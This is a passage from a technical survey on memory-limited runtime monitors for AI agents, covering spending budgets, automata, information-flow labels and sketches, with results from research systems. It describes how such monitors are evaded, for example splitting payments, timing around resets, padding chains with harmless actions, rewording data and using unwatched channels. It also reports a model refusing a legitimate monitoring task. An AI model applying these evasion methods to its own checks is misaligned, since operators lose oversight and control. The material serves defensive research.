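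A language model may do worse than a counter here. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to rate how suspicious these transcripts were, it refused in 80 to 100% of cases, depending on the length. Yang and colleagues think it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering.

One total for all payments is too coarse. If a company's agent pays forty suppliers $2,000 each on a busy day, the limit has to be at least $80,000, and an attacker could take $9,300 on a quieter day without exceeding it. A separate total for each recipient can have a limit of $5,000, which would catch the $9,300 if it all went to one account. An attacker with three bank accounts can still receive $3,100 in each, so the operator might add a shared total for all recipients the company has never paid before.

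Budgets can also depend on purpose. In another test, the user allows payments only for a resort, but the agent spends $500 from the dining funds. A dining budget of zero stops this, as long as the agent can't choose the payment's category.

A total of up to $5,000 in whole dollars fits in 13 bits, so totals for a thousand recipients need about 1.6 kilobytes. But if the totals reset at midnight, an attacker can take $5,000 just before and another $5,000 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents this, but the monitor has to store the time and amount of every payment from the last 24 hours.

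### When a budget limits the harm

A budget monitor assigns each action a charge and blocks any action that would raise the sum of charges above a limit B. This keeps the harm at or below B if the total harm of every possible trace is at most the sum of its charges. The monitor then needs to store only the sum.

Payments meet this condition, because two transfers of $3,100 lose exactly $6,200. The theft of the customer file meets it less easily, because copying the file does no harm by itself and the upload's harm depends on the earlier copies. A budget that ignores those copies has to count every upload as if it contained customer data. Risk scores don't meet the condition either, since a suspicion score of 0.2 doesn't limit the damage.

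The monitor also has to add the charge before the action runs. Otherwise two payments made at the same moment could both pass the check.

### Noisy answers and exact answers

Privacy budgets are the best-known case in which the charges really do add up. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined differential privacy, a property of systems that add random noise to their answers about a database. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ in one person's record. An answer has privacy loss of at most ε if, for every set S of possible answers,

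Pr[answer in S, given D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[answer in S, given D′].

The probability of a series of answers is the product of the probability of each answer given the earlier ones. Changing one person's record multiplies each of these probabilities by at most e^ε, so the ε values add up in the exponent. This holds even if an attacker chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. The total is like the running sum of log-likelihood ratios, except that the monitor adds each term's largest possible value.

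With ε = 0.1 per question and a budget of 1, the monitor allows ten questions and must then refuse all others. An attacker who starts with even odds that Ana is in the database can become at most 73% sure from the ten answers. The answers are less accurate, because the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a count such as the number of employees who earn above some amount. People who might share their answers need a common budget.

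Exact answers have no comparable amount to deduct from a budget. If an agent may report total salaries, someone can ask for the total of a ten-person department and then for the total of everyone in it except Ana. Neither answer alone reveals a salary, but the difference between them is Ana's salary. If the first question had been about another department, the second would have been harmless. In both cases, the count of answered questions is 1 when the second question arrives, so the monitor can't use that count to decide whether to answer.

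In the early 1980s, Francis Chin and Gultekin Özsoyoğlu worked out that an auditor of such totals can store a set of independent equations instead. Each answer gives an equation whose coefficients are 1 for every person included and 0 for everyone else. An answer exposes somebody's salary when adding and subtracting multiples of the equations leaves only that person's salary. For n employees, the auditor needs at most n − 1 independent equations with n coefficients each. For 100 employees, this is up to 9,900 numbers, however many questions people ask.

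The problem becomes harder if each entry can only be 0 or 1, for example to record whether someone has an illness. A total of three for three people then reveals that every entry is 1. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that checking whether a set of totals exposes anyone's 0-or-1 entry is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Refusals can leak information too. If the auditor refuses to add up Ana's and Ben's entries only when the total would expose them, a refusal reveals that the two entries are equal.

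### A bound on irreversible actions

Wu and colleagues use a budget in LoopHarness to limit how many irreversible actions an agent takes without authorization. They prove that the expected number is at most

B + m − 1 + m/δ,

however long the agent runs.

The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions that break written rules, and no language model affects it. The rules require each irreversible action to have a valid permission token, stay within the allowed scope, come from a source entitled to request it, and be part of the agreed task. A counter rises by one for every action that fails any of these checks. LoopHarness tests the counter only after each work item and stops the run if the count has reached B. The test before the one that stops the run finds a count of at most B − 1, and at most m irreversible actions can happen between tests, so the final count is at most B + m − 1.

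The second part of the bound covers actions that the rules allow but the operator wouldn't want. A checking model has to catch these. Wu and colleagues assume that whenever an iteration contains such an action, the checker stops the run with probability at least δ, regardless of what happened before. On average, at most 1/δ such iterations occur, so this part is at most m/δ, where m is the maximum number of actions per iteration. For B = 5, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the whole bound is 6 + 4 = 10 actions.

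The proof also assumes that every irreversible action passes through the counted gate and that nobody can lower the counter. These are engineering requirements, and LoopHarness protects the counter with cryptographic checks. The assumption about δ is much harder to justify. If an attacker finds one kind of action that the checker always misses, δ is zero and the second part of the bound becomes infinite.

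Wu and colleagues tested 18 attack variants designed with knowledge of the defense. The defense stopped at least 50.8% of attempts in every variant, or at least 39.2% when the same model served as both agent and checker. They point out that these figures don't estimate δ, because they include attempts that the written rules could recognize. The bound counts actions, not damage, so emptying an account in one transfer counts the same as sending one unwanted email.

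In another test, the attacker tried to make the agent perform a task more often than its limit allowed. The attack succeeded in 0.5% of 200 runs with the full system, but in 97% without the component that enforces the limits.

### An automaton for the file upload

A finite automaton can track which file holds customer data, which a total can't do. The automaton has a fixed set of states, a starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each action. In the example with two working files, it needs four states, one for each class of histories found earlier.

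| Current state | Copy `customers.csv` to `tmp.csv` | Copy `status.txt` to `tmp.csv` | Copy `tmp.csv` to `report.txt` | Upload `report.txt` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: no customer data in either file | Tmp | Clean | Clean | Allow |
| Tmp: customer data only in `tmp.csv` | Tmp | Clean | Both | Allow |
| Both: customer data in both files | Both | Report | Both | Block |
| Report: customer data only in `report.txt` | Both | Report | Clean | Block |

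An upload never changes the state, whether or not the monitor allows it.

The monitor starts in Clean, where the agent may upload its daily report. When the agent copies the customer file to `tmp.csv`, the state becomes Tmp. An upload is still harmless, because `report.txt` hasn't changed. When the agent then copies `tmp.csv` to `report.txt`, the state becomes Both, and the monitor blocks the same upload command it allowed before.

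The agent can make uploads safe again in two steps. Copying the status file to `tmp.csv` moves the monitor to Report, the state in which `report.txt` still contains the old customer data. Copying `tmp.csv` to `report.txt` then overwrites that data and returns the monitor to Clean.

### What security automata can enforce

Schneider modeled program monitors as security automata. The automaton's table has no entry for a forbidden action, and the monitor stops the program if the program attempts one. These automata may have infinitely many states, so a limit on memory is an additional restriction.

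Even with unlimited memory, such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, a result of Schneider's that Basin and colleagues (2012) summarize. A trace that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing afterward can repair the violation. "Never upload customer data" is a safety property, but "Delete every downloaded customer file eventually" is not, because an agent that hasn't deleted the file yet might still do so. Requiring deletion within twenty steps turns it into a safety property. A monitor that can insert its own actions could instead delete the file itself before the session ends.

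In 2004, Philip Fong studied monitors that remember only which actions have occurred, not in what order or how often. With k possible actions, such a monitor needs k bits. Fong proved that these monitors can enforce fewer policies than Schneider's, but they can still enforce several that organizations use. One is the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has opened one bank's files may not open those of a competitor.

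Fong's monitors work when any two permitted histories with the same set of actions allow the same next actions. The two-file example fails this test. If the agent copies the customer file to `tmp.csv` and then `tmp.csv` to `report.txt`, the monitor must block the upload. If the agent makes the same two copies in the opposite order, `report.txt` receives no customer data and the upload is harmless. The set of actions is the same in both cases. The set also never shrinks, so the monitor can't account for the agent overwriting the customer data.

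Automata built from examples can keep even less memory. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build automata from recorded agent runs by merging all points that follow the same kind of action. Each automaton has one state per kind of action plus a starting state, so its current state records only the latest kind of action. Across twelve datasets, the automata have only 7 to 43 states. Features based on them predicted task failure well, with an AUROC of up to 0.94. But a monitor that kept only the latest kind of action couldn't enforce a rule that depends on whether an approval came ten steps earlier.

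### From written rules to automata

Designers rarely write such tables by hand. They can state a rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "at some earlier point", and let a program build the automaton. *SpecGuard* (2026) does this for conversations. At each turn, the monitor determines which facts are true, such as whether the user has given consent, and uses them to look up the next state. It may need to reread the conversation to determine the facts, but not to update the automaton.

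A rule that refers only to the past needs little memory. The monitor can store whether each part of the rule was true at the previous step, which takes at most one bit per part. Rules about the future can need much more memory, because the automaton that checks them can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the rule.

Some rules don't fit ordinary past-time logic well. *SoK* (2026) gives the example of a limit on the false-alarm rate over a moving window, which requires arithmetic that the logic lacks. *MENTOR* (2026) uses a finite graph for the order of tool calls and a separate solver for their arguments, such as amounts or addresses, which can take an unlimited number of values.

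### Rules about particular files and people

The rule "Get an approval before deleting anything" requires the monitor to keep one bit of state. "Get an approval for each file before deleting that file" requires one bit per file, because any combination of files might have approval. If the rule also requires approval from the file's owner, and owners can change, the monitor may need one bit for every combination of person and file. With 1,000 files and 100 people, that is 100,000 bits. When new files can appear without limit, no finite automaton is large enough, and the monitor needs a table that grows.

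*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a driving system. A rule requires the agent to validate its estimate of a camera's motion before using it to locate moving objects. The agent skips that step and validates only the final result. A monitor that stores only whether a validation has happened could later accept an unvalidated estimate because the agent had validated something else.

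VIGIL records which item each action produced, checked or used, and gives these facts to a solver before allowing the next action. On 152 labeled agent runs, it found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its monitor keeps the trace so far, but a table of validated items would be enough for this rule if an item's validation lapses when the item changes.

Time limits also affect memory. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that allows an export only if consent is less than 24 hours old. The monitor needs the time of the latest consent for each item, and it can delete entries older than a day. Another of their rules forbids a third use of the same device within six hours. For that rule, the monitor can keep just the times of the last two uses.

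### Rules against recorded attacks

The five approval rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks and did about as well on STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks in which a chain of harmless-looking calls ends in a harmful one. The rules flagged the final call in 347 chains, or 71.8%. The other 136 ended in actions that the rules didn't cover, such as changing a spam filter or a calendar entry. Four monitoring programs flagged the same number of chains, so programming errors probably don't explain the misses.

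The 29.3% false-alarm rate comes from 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (95% confidence interval 22% to 38%). Across 22 models, the false-alarm rate varied less than the detection rate. The rules flagged between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs and between 48.4% and 91.7% of successful attacks.

Blocking an attack also requires the alarm to come in time. On AgentDojo, a rule fired before the last harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks and at that call in another 17.7%. In the second group, a monitor that checks calls before they run could still block the last harmful call.

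The recordings contained almost no approvals, so the rules hardly used their memory. Kekatos and colleagues' payee rule does depend on the past, because it flags a transfer only if the recipient is missing from the account data the agent has already retrieved. On banking tasks, switching from flagging every transfer to this rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but on 700 harmless runs from all models, the payee rule removed 75 false alarms. It can't add any, because the simpler rule already flags every transfer.

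Other agent recordings do contain approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks with a simulated user. But those recordings have no attack labels, so they couldn't be used to measure detection.

### Enforcing the order of actions

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the τ-bench tasks to test Agent-C, which enforces rules while the agent is running. One rule allows the agent to retrieve an order only after a successful identity check, and only if the identified customer owns that order. A monitor that stored only one bit, recording that somebody had passed an identity check, would let one customer see another's order.

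Before each tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a solver to check whether the extended trace can still comply with every rule. If it can't, the language model has to generate a different call. Agent-C stores the whole trace without limiting memory use, and it can also query the shop's database. To check the rule about orders, it would be enough to keep a list of the customers identified so far and query the database.

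| Agent and tasks | Followed the rules without Agent-C | Caused harm in adversarial tasks without Agent-C | Completed within the rules, without Agent-C | Completed within the rules, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 29.4% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 3.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 11.8% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 2.0% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

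With Agent-C, all four combinations followed the rules 100% of the time and caused no harm in the adversarial tasks. The agents also completed slightly more ordinary tasks, probably because they could correct a forbidden call. With the open model Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds instead of 333.

The perfect scores are not very surprising, because Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never lets through a call that breaks its rules, and the test measures compliance with the same policies. Each business had only 17 adversarial tasks, each built around a goal that the policy forbids. The experiment therefore shows that the program works and doesn't interfere with useful tasks, but not that its rules would cover a new kind of attack.

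The guarantee also depends on accurate records. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool, `action_confirmed`, for recording a customer's confirmation. A manipulated agent might call it when the customer hasn't confirmed anything.

### How many attacks can a few rules catch?

Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, argues that a fixed set of rules works only if attacks resemble one another. Zhang's rules forbid a particular action within five steps of certain trigger actions. Each combination of trigger and forbidden action is a pattern. If each rule catches one pattern, the share of attacks that n rules can catch is at most the combined share of the n most common patterns. For example, if the three most common patterns make up 40%, 20% and 10% of attacks, three rules can catch at most 70%.

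Zhang derived eight rules from attacks on GPT-4o-mini and tested them on eight models. The table also gives the entropy of the attack patterns, which is higher when attacks are spread over more patterns.

| Model | Entropy (bits) | Calculated ceiling for eight rules | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
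| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

The share of attacks caught falls steadily as entropy rises. But the theorem doesn't explain the decline well, and it doesn't apply to automata in general.

One broad rule can cover many patterns, although the proof assumes that each rule catches only one. A rule against paying unknown recipients applies whether the agent first checked the balance, read an email or looked up a profile. The five broad rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged at least 48.4% of successful attacks on every model they tested. They also flagged many harmless runs, whereas Zhang switched off two of the eight rules because they raised false alarms on more than 5% of harmless tasks. The number of rules matters less than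 how broad they can be before they interfere with ordinary work.

High entropy doesn't even limit narrow rules in the way Zhang claims. According to a corollary of the theorem, one rule can catch at most half of all attacks if the entropy is 1 bit or more. But if 90% of attacks follow one pattern and the rest are spread evenly over 64 others, the entropy is about 1.07 bits and one rule still catches 90% of attacks.

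The entropy estimate for Gemini 2.5 Flash is also doubtful. Of the 135 attacks that the monitor missed, Zhang sorted 54 into seven clusters and left 81 unclustered. The reported entropy of 2.81 bits is what seven equally large clusters would give if the unclustered attacks were ignored. Counting each unclustered attack as a separate pattern gives about 5.9 bits, while counting them all as one pattern gives about 2.1. The calculated ceiling of 27% doesn't match the clusters either, since they alone contain 40% of the missed attacks.

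Zhang calculated the patterns for every model from missed attacks only. For the GPT and DeepSeek models, one pattern reportedly makes up 96% of attacks. If that means 96% of missed attacks, one more rule might catch nearly all of them, but the figure doesn't explain why the existing rules caught the other attacks.

New rules derived from attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash caught no more than the old ones. Zhang takes this as confirmation of the theorem, but a ceiling of 27% would have allowed a large improvement over 6%. For the other models, a simpler explanation of the differences is that rules derived from GPT-4o-mini work less well on models that carry out attacks differently.

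Regardless of the number of patterns, the rules also discard a trigger after five steps, so an attacker can evade them by inserting five harmless actions before the forbidden one. One extra bit per rule would let the monitor keep a record of the trigger for the whole session, but this would cause more false alarms in long sessions.

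## Labels that follow data from step to step

The automaton for the file upload needs one state for every combination of files that might hold customer data, so ten files require 1,024 states. A monitor can avoid listing these states by attaching a label to each file and updating the labels whenever data moves. A label records that a file's contents derive from a protected source, but not how they got there. If `report.txt` holds customer data, it has the same label whether the data arrived in one copy or through fifty temporary files.

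A label therefore summarizes the data's history without recording its route. That is enough for a rule that only forbids uploading customer data, because the route doesn't affect any later decision. Other rules may need more detail. Suppose two files are labeled "sensitive", one because it draws on the customer list and the other because it draws on an unreleased price list. If the company then publishes its prices, only the second file may leave, but both still have the same label. To tell them apart, the monitor has to record the source in the label.

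When an action combines data, the result takes a label at least as restrictive as the label on each input. A label can list who may read the data. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses such lists in a command shell for agents. If Ana, Ben and Chris may read one document and Ben, Chris and Dana may read another, only Ben and Chris may read a text that draws on both. A separate label marks data from untrusted sources, such as web pages, so that the shell can stop that data from influencing risky actions.

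### One label for the session or one per file

The simplest design keeps one label for the whole session and changes it from public to sensitive when the agent reads the customer file. The table compares this design with one that labels each file separately, using the three traces from the customer-file example.

| Upload of `report.txt` | One label for the session | One label per file |
|---|---|---|
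| Trace A: the report is a copy of the customer file | Block | Block |
| Trace B: the upload comes before the customer file is read | Allow | Allow |
| Trace B, with a second upload at the end | Block | Block |
| Trace C: the report is a copy of the status file | Block | Allow |

The two designs differ only on trace C. With file labels, `tmp.csv` and then `report.txt` become sensitive in trace A, but both stay public in trace C.

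The memory needed for file labels grows with the number of files. Yes-or-no labels for a million files take 125 kilobytes, while recording which of 1,000 users may read each file takes 1,000 bits per file, or 125 megabytes in total. Kim and colleagues store each label with the file itself, so the label survives renaming and the end of the session.

### How Tether infers a copy

A command such as `python tidy.py` doesn't show which files it copies. Tether, the system by Sistla and colleagues that runs each command in a disposable layer, infers this from the command's requests to the operating system. It keeps a list of the files each process has read and passes the list on when one process sends its output to another. When a process writes to a file, Tether records a plain write if the list is empty, a copy if it has one file, and a combination if it has several. If the process prints to the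 screen, Tether treats the agent as having read every file on the process's list.

The agent's context, the text currently in its language model's input, also has a label. The main label updates, excluding those for folders, are as follows.

| Inferred action | New label |
|---|---|
| Copy one file over another | The destination takes the source's label |
| Combine several files | The destination takes the most restrictive source label |
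| The agent reads a file | The context takes the more restrictive of its own label and the file's |
| The agent writes to a file from its context | The file takes the more restrictive of its own label and the context's |

Copying a file also copies its label, so a single rule against uploading sensitive files works no matter how many times a file has been copied. Overwriting a sensitive file with a public one changes the overwritten file's label back to public, as in the four-state automaton.

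However, the example policy of Sistla and colleagues allows an upload to an outside site only if both the file and the context are public. Tether will therefore block the upload in trace C if the agent has displayed the customer file. Under this policy, file labels help only when the agent moves sensitive files without reading them. The restriction is reasonable because an agent that has seen the customer file could reveal a fact about it by choosing which of two harmless files to upload.

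Tether also assumes that if a script reads `a.txt` and then writes to `b.txt`, it has copied data between them, even when what it writes is unrelated. This causes some false alarms, but the opposite assumption would miss real copies.

### Rules that search a log

A monitor can instead keep a log of actions and search it when the agent tries to upload something. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes how to write rules in a language called Dogwood that check a request against the session's history. Sistla and colleagues wrote Dogwood rules for their upload example. By default, these rules cover at most the past 24 hours, so an agent can evade them by copying the file and waiting a day before uploading it.

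Each rule also covers a fixed number of copies, which a longer window would not change. One rule finds a direct copy from the protected file to the uploaded one. Trace A goes through `tmp.csv`, so it needs a second rule that links two steps. With three copy-like actions and chains of up to four steps, the designer has to cover 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a five-step chain evades them all. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the protected one. This would catch chains of any length within the window, but it would also block harmless uploads like the one in trace C.

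Sistla and colleagues compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Claude Code that uses a language model to review commands. Their test data were recorded runs of coding and system-administration agents. They didn't run Dogwood on this data, because its sandbox doesn't support arbitrary programs.

| Monitor | Attack runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
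| Auto Mode, default rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. The team also revised the policy using benchmark runs until it no longer blocked too much harmless work, so the false-alarm rate may be higher on new tasks. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and 17 came from reads of sensitive files, for example by searches that opened every file on the machine.

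### Checking where a value came from

Labels restrict where protected data may go, but a monitor can also require that a value come from a particular place. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write a policy for each task before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions. If the user asks to refund whoever sent money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to a sender and in an amount that appear in last week's list. The monitor keeps its position in an automaton and any earlier results that later checks need.

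To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy still allowed any sequence of tool calls that reached the attacker's goal. On 949 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of attacks, depending on the model that wrote the policy. A plain allowlist, which only names the tools allowed for the task, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a collection of longer tasks in which the attacks mostly use tools the task itself needs. There, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the allowlist ruled out 32.4%.

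Memory explains only part of this improvement. Sapien can also fix a recipient's address in advance. This requires no memory, but a list of tool names can't do it. Tiffany and colleagues didn't test the two features separately.

They sorted the AgentDojo attacks that Sapien missed into three groups:

- In 82.1% of them, the harm depended on meaning. Usually it lay in text the agent wrote, such as the body of an email, and in some cases the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted document.
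- Another 16.1% used reading tools that the policy had left unrestricted, for example to visit an attacker's web page.
- In the remaining 1.8%, the policy was looser than it could have been.

One attack that only makes the agent output a particular sentence accounts for 36% of misses. It involves no tool call, so a monitor of tool calls can't stop it.

Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than an agent without a policy. It also took 66 to 144 seconds per task on average, compared with 12 to 62 without a policy. Most of the extra time was spent writing the policy.

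### State kept outside the agents

When several agents share a task, it is possible that none of them knows where the data came from. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts the data into a budget report, and a sales agent, which sees only the report, sends it to a customer.

OpenAgentFlow routes the actions of all agents through one checkpoint. When a protected source returns a value such as a phone number, the checkpoint stores the value, its type and its source. It then searches later messages and files for stored values, whichever agent produces them. The checkpoint doesn't rely on what agents report about the origin of their data, so a manipulated agent can't make a protected value pass as unprotected by giving it a false source.

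On 300 constructed cases, OpenAgentFlow blocked 95.3% of attacks and 7.8% of harmless actions. When Chen and colleagues gave AgentSpec, another rule-based monitor, a shared record of the session, it blocked 94.2% of attacks and 8.6% of harmless actions. The shared record therefore probably matters more than the rest of OpenAgentFlow's design. Most of OpenAgentFlow's errors came from disguised values that its matching didn't recognize and harmless identifiers that looked like protected values.

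### Information in new words

Language models constantly rewrite what they read, so a label based on matching text can disappear. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) gives the example "Fixed critical bug in Project Titan authentication", where the project is under a confidentiality agreement. In a first rewrite, the bug becomes an issue in the "flagship project", and a second leaves only "Improved login security". A monitor that searches for "Titan" misses both versions.

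The cautious solution is to label data by its source instead of its wording. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that registers every summary or paraphrase as a new record with the combined restrictions of all its sources. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows why this matters for untrusted information. In one test, an attacker planted a false claim that a software project had changed its database. A coding assistant that gave little weight to web sources ignored the claim there, but accepted it every time it came through a trusted tool. When the claim kept its untrusted label as it passed through the tool, the attack never worked, but the assistant also ignored a true correction from an untrusted source.

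*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tracks data by meaning as well as wording. It keeps a graph of what the agent has read and checks outgoing data against it for shared phrases and similar meaning. On 400 scenarios built for the purpose, it found 93.5% of the flows from source to destination, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. This is much better than matching exact words, but an attacker can keep rewording the data until the similarity is too low to detect. Rewording doesn't remove labels inherited from sources, but those labels also restrict many harmless summaries.

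### Channels outside the monitor's view

A label also disappears if data move through a channel the monitor doesn't watch. Early versions of Tether missed hard links, which give one file a second name. When Sistla and colleagues had another agent try to bypass Tether, 40% of the attacks succeeded at first, and none succeeded after the team fixed the gaps.

Tether still can't follow data through databases or background processes. It can block these channels entirely, but many ordinary tasks need them. OpenAgentFlow protects only actions that pass through its checkpoint. In a test on an Android emulator, it blocked 82.5% of attacks, a smaller share than in the constructed cases.

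Some attacks move no protected data, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that a monitor can judge 28.2% of the runs in one of their two test collections, and 22.1% in the other, only by examining the content, so better tracking would not help with those runs.

### When everything becomes sensitive

Labels that can only become more restrictive tend to spread, a problem known as label creep. If each tool call has a 5% chance of bringing sensitive data into the agent's context, there is a 64% chance that the context is sensitive after 20 calls. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes the same problem for untrusted data, where a single web excerpt can make a session's entire memory unusable. Labeling each memory separately avoids this, but the monitor must then identify which sources each memory came from, and an attacker can write text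 that obscures those sources.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated how labels spread through teams of agents. Each randomly generated task had 20 tool calls, some marked as sensitive, and any agent that received sensitive information stayed sensitive. With five agents and four sensitive calls, the share of affected calls was about five percentage points higher when messages went through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly. Using more agents or giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced the share, but labels still spread under the best arrangement. The simulation measured only this spread, so it doesn't show how much useful work a real monitor would block.

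One remedy, described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), is to keep untrusted text away from the model that plans the agent's actions and have a second model process it. Another is to let labeled data out under specific conditions. In *SafeFlow* (2026), labels accumulate until a rule confirms that an action is necessary for the task and its target is authorized. A model's explanation can't remove a label, which is sensible because an attacker who controls the model could make it write such an explanation.

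Kim and colleagues let the user decide on exceptions. They compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 percentage points on office work and 9.7 on command-line tasks. Fewer requests may make each one more useful. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate.

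### Violations that no single run reveals

An agent can also leak information through its choices, without copying any data. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduling assistant that is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same busy slot is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable on its own, but comparing the runs shows that the choice depended on the secret.

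To define the violation, let x(t) be the request in run t, D(t) the information the assistant may reveal, and y(t) the offer it makes. The rule is that for any two runs t and t′,

if x(t) = x(t′) and D(t) = D(t′), then y(t) = y(t′).

A single run always satisfies this rule, because it makes the same offer as itself. A monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through and miss every violation. Storing the complete trace doesn't help, because the proof holds no matter how much the monitor remembers about the run.

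Much of this result follows from the definition, under which any alarm about a single run is false. The result also requires that the assistant have some freedom to choose, because if the policy told it always to offer the earliest free slot, any other offer would be a visible violation in a single run. It also requires that the monitor not know how the assistant chooses.

Pandey and colleagues also gave such pairs of runs to nine language models. When the models checked one action at a time, eight of them flagged nothing in 30 trials, and the ninth flagged an action in three. When they were given both runs, eight models detected the violation in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17. Pandey and colleagues don't report how often the models flagged harmless pairs.

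### What it costs to compare runs

An operator who doesn't want to compare runs can accept false alarms and have the monitor block every offer after the assistant has seen why the user is busy, much as Tether's policy blocks uploads once the context is sensitive. The operator could also show the assistant only the free and busy times, which prevents the leak but also any legitimate use of the hidden details.

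Comparing runs requires two runs that differ only in the secret. Real calendars rarely provide such pairs, so the monitor would have to change the secret and run the assistant again. This roughly doubles the computation, and the second run needs simulated tools so that it doesn't send real invitations.

One extra run is enough only if the assistant always makes the same choice in the same situation. Language models often choose at random, so two offers may differ by chance. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 in 50% of runs with an ordinary meeting and in 60% with an interview. An auditor would need about 390 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of runs can settle the question with certainty for every possible assistant.

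An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 done this way found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% with 95% confidence. The first analysis had found a significant difference, but that came from software that counted a word in the replies, and the slots offered were identical.

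## Sketches and what they provably cannot keep

Labels, running totals and approval lists need an entry for every file, recipient or person, so they grow with the number of items. A sketch is a small randomized summary of a long stream, used to answer one kind of question approximately. Sketches rely on hash functions, which turn an item, such as a customer number, into a random-looking number that is always the same for that item.

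| Sign of an attack | Sketch | Memory in the examples below |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has touched this record before | Bloom filter | 1.2 megabytes for a million records |
| One target comes up very often | Count-Min sketch | 34 kilobytes for a million actions |
| The agent touches many different targets | HyperLogLog | 768 bytes, however many targets |

### Records the agent has already read

Suppose an agent is allowed to read restricted customer records and upload reports about customers. The operator wants an alarm if the agent uploads a report about a customer whose record it has read, even if it read the record months earlier. The monitor therefore has to store the set of records the agent has read and check whether the customer's record is in it.

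Burton Bloom proposed a compact way to do this in 1970. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (2025) defines the standard Bloom filter as a string of m bits, all initially 0, with k different hash functions. When the agent reads a record, each hash function maps the record to one bit, and the monitor sets these bits to 1. When the agent uploads a report, the monitor checks the k bits for the record in question and raises an alarm if all of them are 1, since any 0 would mean the agent has never read the record.

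The filter never misses a record the agent has read, because no bit ever returns to 0. But other records may happen to have set all k bits of an unread one. After n records, a given bit is still 0 with probability of about e^(−kn/m), so the false-alarm rate per unread record is about

(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

The false-alarm rate is lowest when k = (m/n) ln 2. A rate of ε then takes about 1.44 n log₂(1/ε) bits. A 1% rate takes seven hash functions and about 9.6 bits per record, which is 1.2 megabytes for a million records.

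The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per record or per report. If a report covers 100 customers whose records the agent never read, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate per record has a 63% chance of raising a false alarm. Lowering the rate to 0.01% per record reduces that chance to about 1% but doubles the memory.

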